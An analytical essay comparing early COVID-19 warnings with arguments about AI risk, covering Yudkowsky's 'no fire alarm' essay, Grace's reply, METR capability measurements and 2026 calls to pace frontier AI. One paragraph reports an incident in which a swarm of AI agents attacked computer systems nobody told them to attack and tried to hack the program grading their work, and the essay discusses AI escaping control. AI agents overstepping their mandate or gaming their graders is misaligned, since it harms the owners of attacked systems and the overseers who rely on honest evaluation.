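David Karger, commenting on Aaronson's post, asked how many supposedly unreliable people had been wrong this time. You can always find someone whose last guess was correct. Aaronson replied that everyone should still put somewhat more trust in those who were right, and that he was multiplying his usual adjustment by a thousand because so much was at stake. High stakes make it more valuable to know who is reliable, but they don't make one correct prediction stronger evidence of reliability.

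Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful forecaster warns about 80% of the outbreaks that become disasters and 20% of those that don't, while an alarmist warns about all of them. A correct warning about COVID-19 counts against people who never worry, but it slightly favours the alarmist, who was certain to give it, over the forecaster, who was only 80% likely to. To tell the two apart, you need to know what each said about SARS in 2003, swine flu in 2009 and Ebola in 2014, none of which was a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The forecaster had about an even chance of staying quiet through all three, while the alarmist would have warned about every one.

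The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, whom Alexander praises for calling preparation a civic duty in February 2020, had also warned about Ebola in 2014, quoting a CDC projection of a million cases by the end of the year. There were about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count this against her, because warnings like hers may have helped to contain Ebola and she had said only that it might become a catastrophe. That is a fair defence of preparing, but it also means that her being right about COVID-19 is weak evidence that she can tell a dangerous outbreak from a harmless one.

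### Groceries and lockdowns

Cheap precautions don't require that ability. A precaution is worth taking if it costs less than the chance of disaster multiplied by the loss it would prevent. At a 10% risk, $100 of supplies is worth buying if it would prevent more than $1,000 of loss in a pandemic. That threshold falls to $526 at the 19% from Metaculus and rises to about $3,300 at 3%. Someone who spent $100 on each of SARS, swine flu, Ebola and COVID-19 would come out ahead if the supplies were worth more than $400 during COVID-19, or less if they ate the food bought for the other three.

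A thousand dollars isn't much to spend on supplies. American government agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million, so reducing one person's risk of dying by one in 10,000 is worth $1,000. At a fatality rate of 0.66%, the supplies would be worth their price if having them at home reduced that person's chance of infection by 1.5 percentage points. A healthy thirty-year-old would need a much larger reduction, though most people also have someone older to avoid infecting.

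Expensive measures are much harder to justify by the same formula. If closing a country's economy for two months costs $1 trillion, a 10% risk justifies it only if it would avert more than $10 trillion of harm, or $20 trillion if it has an even chance of working. Alexander overlooks this when he writes that quarantines and social distancing would be worthwhile if they had a 10 or 20% chance of averting catastrophe. He is using the chance that the catastrophe comes, which is higher than the chance that a given measure averts it. By mid-March 2020 the chance of catastrophe was close to 100% in Britain, and the remaining dispute was about what would work.

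Being alarmed doesn't settle whether the post was right. In *Factfulness* (2018), the Swedish doctor Hans Rosling describes approving a roadblock in Mozambique in 1981 to contain a disease he feared was contagious. Women and children who couldn't take the road to market went by boat instead, and about twenty of them drowned. The disease turned out to come from badly prepared cassava.

In Downing Street, the officials who planned for a single peak of infections and the advisers who wanted a lockdown both expected a great many deaths. They disagreed about whether suppression would prevent those deaths or postpone them to the winter. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* rejects the criticism that the March lockdown was wrong. Falkovich's own policy in late February was to shut everything down "and take some time to think this through", but a year later he wasn't confident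 either way.

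## Whether AI is a similar case

Falkovich took the smoke experiment from an argument about AI. He writes that "Eliezer reminded us" of it, a reference to Eliezer Yudkowsky's October 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. Because both pieces rely on the same experiment, anyone whom Yudkowsky had already persuaded shouldn't count the 2020 post as a second, independent argument. The pandemic did offer a real danger to test the idea on.

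### Yudkowsky's fire alarm

Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm is weak evidence of a fire. He can't recall leaving a building for an alarm and finding a real fire, and smoke under a door is better evidence. People leave because the alarm creates common knowledge that leaving is acceptable. He infers that people who hesitate at smoke aren't really unsure whether there is a fire, because if they were, they would hesitate even more at an alarm.

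Eliezer Yudkowsky was answering AI researchers who thought AGI was too distant to prepare for. Their position implies waiting for an event that shows it is time to start, and he argues that no such event will come. Even the people at the front of a field, who know more about it than anyone else, misjudge how close they are. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew in 1903. Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and he produced one three years later.

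People can also explain away each AI milestone. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned something about AI, but they also learned that chess was easier than it looked. Yudkowsky took AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, more seriously, but he granted that anyone could say Go was easier than it looked too.

He also thought the experts hadn't worked out their forecasts. At a conference where a panel agreed that AGI was far off, he asked for the least impressive thing they were confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered tentatively. He also cites a survey of machine-learning researchers by Grace and colleagues. Their combined forecast was an even chance that machines would master every occupation in 121 years, but a random subset who were asked about every task instead gave 44 years. The order of the questions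 may explain some of the gap, because the first group had just put dates on several individual jobs.

Yudkowsky expects the signs to stay arguable until somebody has built AGI, so anyone who waits for an agreed signal will start too late. He offers a test for people who feel too uncertain to act. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of AGI within some number of years can imagine that everyone else on Earth thinks so too and agrees on the right response. If acting now would then feel very different, their hesitation didn't come from uncertainty about the date.

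The test works well for groceries, because beans feed you whether or not your neighbours have bought any. If imagining the neighbours' approval makes you readier to buy, embarrassment was probably holding you back. But the test works badly for actions that depend on other people joining in. An AI laboratory might be willing to slow down in the imagined world because its competitors would be slowing down too. And if everyone had arrived at an estimate of 50%, their agreement would be a reason to trust that estimate more.

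Yudkowsky doubts that a shock would prompt anyone to act. His "law of continued failure" holds that an institution failing badly now will also fail after the next warning. His example is a country careless enough to protect every bank account with the same kind of nine-digit number. He argues that it won't fix the system after thieves steal a hundred million of these numbers, because a country able to learn from the theft wouldn't have set up such a system.

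### Alarms that people ignore

Grace agreed with about half of the essay, but not with its account of fire alarms. In the filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm also rings, and the people sitting among actors still stay in the room. She collected a month of tweets from people ignoring alarms, including one in an airport and one in a hospital. She also described a 1979 fire at a Woolworths store that killed ten people, all in the restaurant, reportedly because some diners wanted to finish their meals or pay before leaving, though she wasn't sure how well supported that explanation was.

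Tweets and a video are weak evidence, but Kinateder and Warren's evacuation experiment supports her, because it used a fire alarm as the danger signal. In the real room, nearly everyone stayed when the actor beside them ignored the alarm and left when the actor walked out, so the alarm alone evidently didn't make leaving feel safe. This is evidence against Yudkowsky's theory of alarms and supports what Falkovich was trying to do.

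Grace also finds the theory hard to state precisely. If alarms rarely mean fire, they can't create common knowledge of a fire. And if people sometimes stay put, nobody who hears an alarm can be sure that everyone agrees it is time to go. She suggests alarms may help simply by giving a cautious person something objective to point to if the others laugh.

Her larger claim is that societies respond to dangers even though they rarely have fire alarms for them. If most people once thought the Earth was flat, evidence, discussion and a few people willing to look silly first could change their minds without a single dramatic event. She expects concern about AI to grow the same way, though more slowly than it should.

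Grace and Yudkowsky agree that embarrassment biases the conversation towards calm, that people should correct for this themselves, and that nobody should wait for an alarm. But Yudkowsky expects people to remain about as uncertain as they were in 2017 until very near the end, so he thinks they can only act now or act too late. Grace expects the evidence to improve before then, so that people can choose when to act. On her view, somebody who was unconvinced in 2017 could reasonably have kept watching the evidence.

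### COVID as a rehearsal

As soon as the post appeared, a reader named Sammy Martin brought its argument back to AI. He commented that the outbreak was "partly a test run" for an existential risk, one that threatens humanity's survival. He said he could easily imagine facing a similar one-in-five chance that a dangerously fast AI takeoff was a few months away.

In June, Martin (2020) thanked "Seeing the Smoke" in *Coronavirus as a test-run for X-risks* and wrote that governments had planned as badly as he expected, but that they and the public had then reacted far more strongly than he expected. Behavioural scientists advising the British government had been nearly certain that people wouldn't obey a strict lockdown, but compliance was higher than expected. On 1 March, Wei Dai had predicted between 190 and 760 million deaths worldwide. By June, professional forecasters put the chance of more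 than 80 million deaths at 1%. In the United States, each infected person went on to infect about one other, because people grew careful when cases rose and careless when cases fell.

This is evidence against a strict law of continued failure, since many of the governments that wasted February shut their countries down in March, but Martin thought planning remained as weak as ever. He sketched an AI version in which nobody learns from small disasters and officials reassure the public, until everyone suddenly panics and restricts AI just before the crisis, or just too late. One commenter saw a weakness in the comparison, because people who stayed at home protected themselves. The strong reaction to COVID therefore didn't require much public spirit, but responding to other risks may require more.

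Martin's post links to Krakovna (2020), *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*. Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher at DeepMind, considers a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the economy over several years. Optimists expect those years to give institutions time to learn from weaker systems, respond to warnings and agree that there is a problem. She argues that COVID offered the same opportunities and most institutions wasted them. Experience with SARS didn't carry over to a virus that spreads without symptoms. Western countries had at least a month to buy protective equipment, and most didn't. People were still calling the virus "just like the flu" in March. In a later review she added that governments had reacted faster to the Omicron variant, which gave her some hope that practice helps. Krakovna invokes the "no fire alarm" hypothesis but doesn't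 mention Falkovich.

The comparison reached a much larger audience in February 2026, through an essay by Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI. The version published in Fortune, Shumer (2026), *Something big is happening in AI*, asks readers to think back to February 2020, when someone stockpiling toilet paper would have seemed to spend too much time online. Shumer thinks AI is in the "this seems overblown" phase of something much bigger than COVID. The Fortune version doesn't mention Falkovich either, but it similarly offers readers the honest version of Shumer's views. He says he had been giving friends a polite version because the honest one sounded mad.

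Shumer had more to gain than Falkovich. He sells AI and invests in it, and he tells readers to pay for the best models and follow him to learn which models are best. He also promises that an hour of practice a day will put them ahead of 99% of the people around them, though he admits this advantage will disappear once everyone catches on.

Critics replied quickly to Shumer's essay. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, accept that AI can complete long, complex tasks at record speed, but call his tone and his other conclusions irresponsible. The talk-show host John Coogan, in *AI Is Not Covid*, disputes the comparison. According to TBPN Digest's *Is something big happening?* (2026), the objection is that AI will affect one industry after another, while the virus threatened everybody at once. Pedro Pavón, in *A response to Matt Shumer's AI Essay*, adds that COVID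 spread regardless of human institutions, whereas AI has to get through markets, regulation, procurement and liability rules.

Those are good reasons to doubt that law firms will change within a year. They are weaker reasons to doubt the danger Yudkowsky had in mind, because a company that uses AI to build better AI doesn't have to wait for other firms to buy it. COVID's spread also depended partly on what people did, as Martin's point about American infections shows.

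### How far the parallel goes

Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* reported in February 2026 that many people in tech compare AI to the pandemic because something that keeps doubling looks small for a long time. The usual evidence for this doubling comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person if the model can complete it half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, had also estimated tenfold yearly growth, up from threefold before 2024, and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, but METR's November figure shows no slowdown yet.

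Confirmed COVID-19 cases outside China were doubling every 3.6 days in early March 2020, about thirty times faster than this measure of AI. At the AI measure's slower pace, Falkovich's two-week lead over the supermarket crowds would correspond to fourteen months.

The two curves also measure different things. Twice as many infections means about twice as many deaths. The best public models reached 27 hours in November and would reach 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, after another year at the same pace, but nobody can tell from that curve when a model becomes dangerous.

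The measurements are also hard to interpret. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In March she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this already looked much too conservative, because a new model had reached about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, but it comes from a newer and harder set of tasks, so it doesn't show whether she was right in January or in March.

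In 2020, epidemiologists could compare COVID-19 with SARS, swine flu and Ebola, and anyone could check what a forecaster had said about each. Forecasters have no comparable record on AI disasters, because no AI has escaped human control and caused one. But there have been smaller incidents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes one that involved Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and Anthropic's rival OpenAI. He says a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had told them to attack and tried to hack the program grading their work, though nobody was hurt. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet's computing power, and he wants every leading company to act as if the incident had been its own.

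COVID case counts also came out daily, so people who misjudged the virus in February knew it by April. Much of the evidence about AI, by contrast, comes from inside companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence was open to several interpretations. This seriously weakens the analogy with Martin's cautious Americans, who could adjust their behaviour because they could see the danger rise and fall.

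Experts also disagree more about AI than they did about COVID-19 in the last week of February 2020, when most of the disagreement was about how bad the pandemic would be and what to do. AI researchers can read the same report and disagree about what happens next. METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took this to mean that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds the next generation of AI without people, might be less than a year away. Tom Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also concluded that AI would automate AI research sooner than he had thought. But he was less sure that this would lead to runaway progress, because a shortage of computing power might still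 limit it.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan are more sceptical about the effects. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), they expect AI to keep improving quickly but think people and organisations will determine how fast it changes the world. They see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results a computer can check and open-ended ones. METR's tests give them some support. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

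The parallel is weakest on private preparation. Shumer recommends a $20 monthly subscription, some savings and caution about new debt, which are sensible steps for someone who might lose a job. None of them would help against an AI that had escaped control, and neither would stockpiling. Reducing that danger means changing what a few companies do, through research, regulation or pressure from their own staff. One person might give up a career to contribute to any of those and make no difference, so the calculation that justified buying $100 of groceries in 2020 doesn't apply.

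### The 2017 prediction in late 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. In September, Amodei wrote that companies must slow the improvement of their models. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed laws that would let governments block risky training, and said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that OpenAI also supports pacing.

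Yudkowsky didn't foresee this in his essay. He expected the heads of major research groups to keep writing articles about the folly of fearing AI until AGI arrived. He also wrote that there would never be a time when people could talk about AGI being imminent "without fear of looking stupid or frightened", but people at the leading companies now can. He could answer that AGI isn't here yet and that the mood might turn, as it has before. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, dates the peak of worry about AI risk to 2023 and 2024, and says a backlash followed. Grace expected a "slower ratcheting" of concern, which implies that concern wouldn't fall.

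Yudkowsky's central prediction has held, because no sign has been universally accepted. But a few prominent dissenters are enough to make that prediction come true. By the same standard, COVID-19 had no fire alarm either, because people were still disputing how dangerous it was while their governments were closing schools.

The order of events in 2026 looks more like Grace's account, in which some people speak early and make it less embarrassing for others. An open letter helps with this because every signer can see the other names. But the evidence also changed. Amodei says he changed his mind because of the incident with the swarm and AI's growing role since the summer in building its successors. As with Falkovich's stock sale, it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the evidence and how much from not being alone.

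Amodei also says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Yudkowsky had warned that people who say "later" keep saying it. Amodei said it about slowing down, but stopped saying so within three years. He hadn't postponed the research itself. The 2017 essay cites a paper he co-wrote in 2016 as proof that useful work was already possible.

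People who call for a slowdown now face suspicion more than ridicule. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Karpf is willing to suppose that Amodei's concern is genuine. But he points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and asks why the industry should police itself, an objection that would remain even if everyone felt free to call for a slowdown.

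Slowing down would still be hard. Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support, and that the last step of his plan needs the cooperation of authoritarian states. Falkovich could buy his beans regardless of what anyone else did, but a company that slows down alone may only give the lead to a less careful one. Anthropic's six weeks are about 40% of one doubling time.
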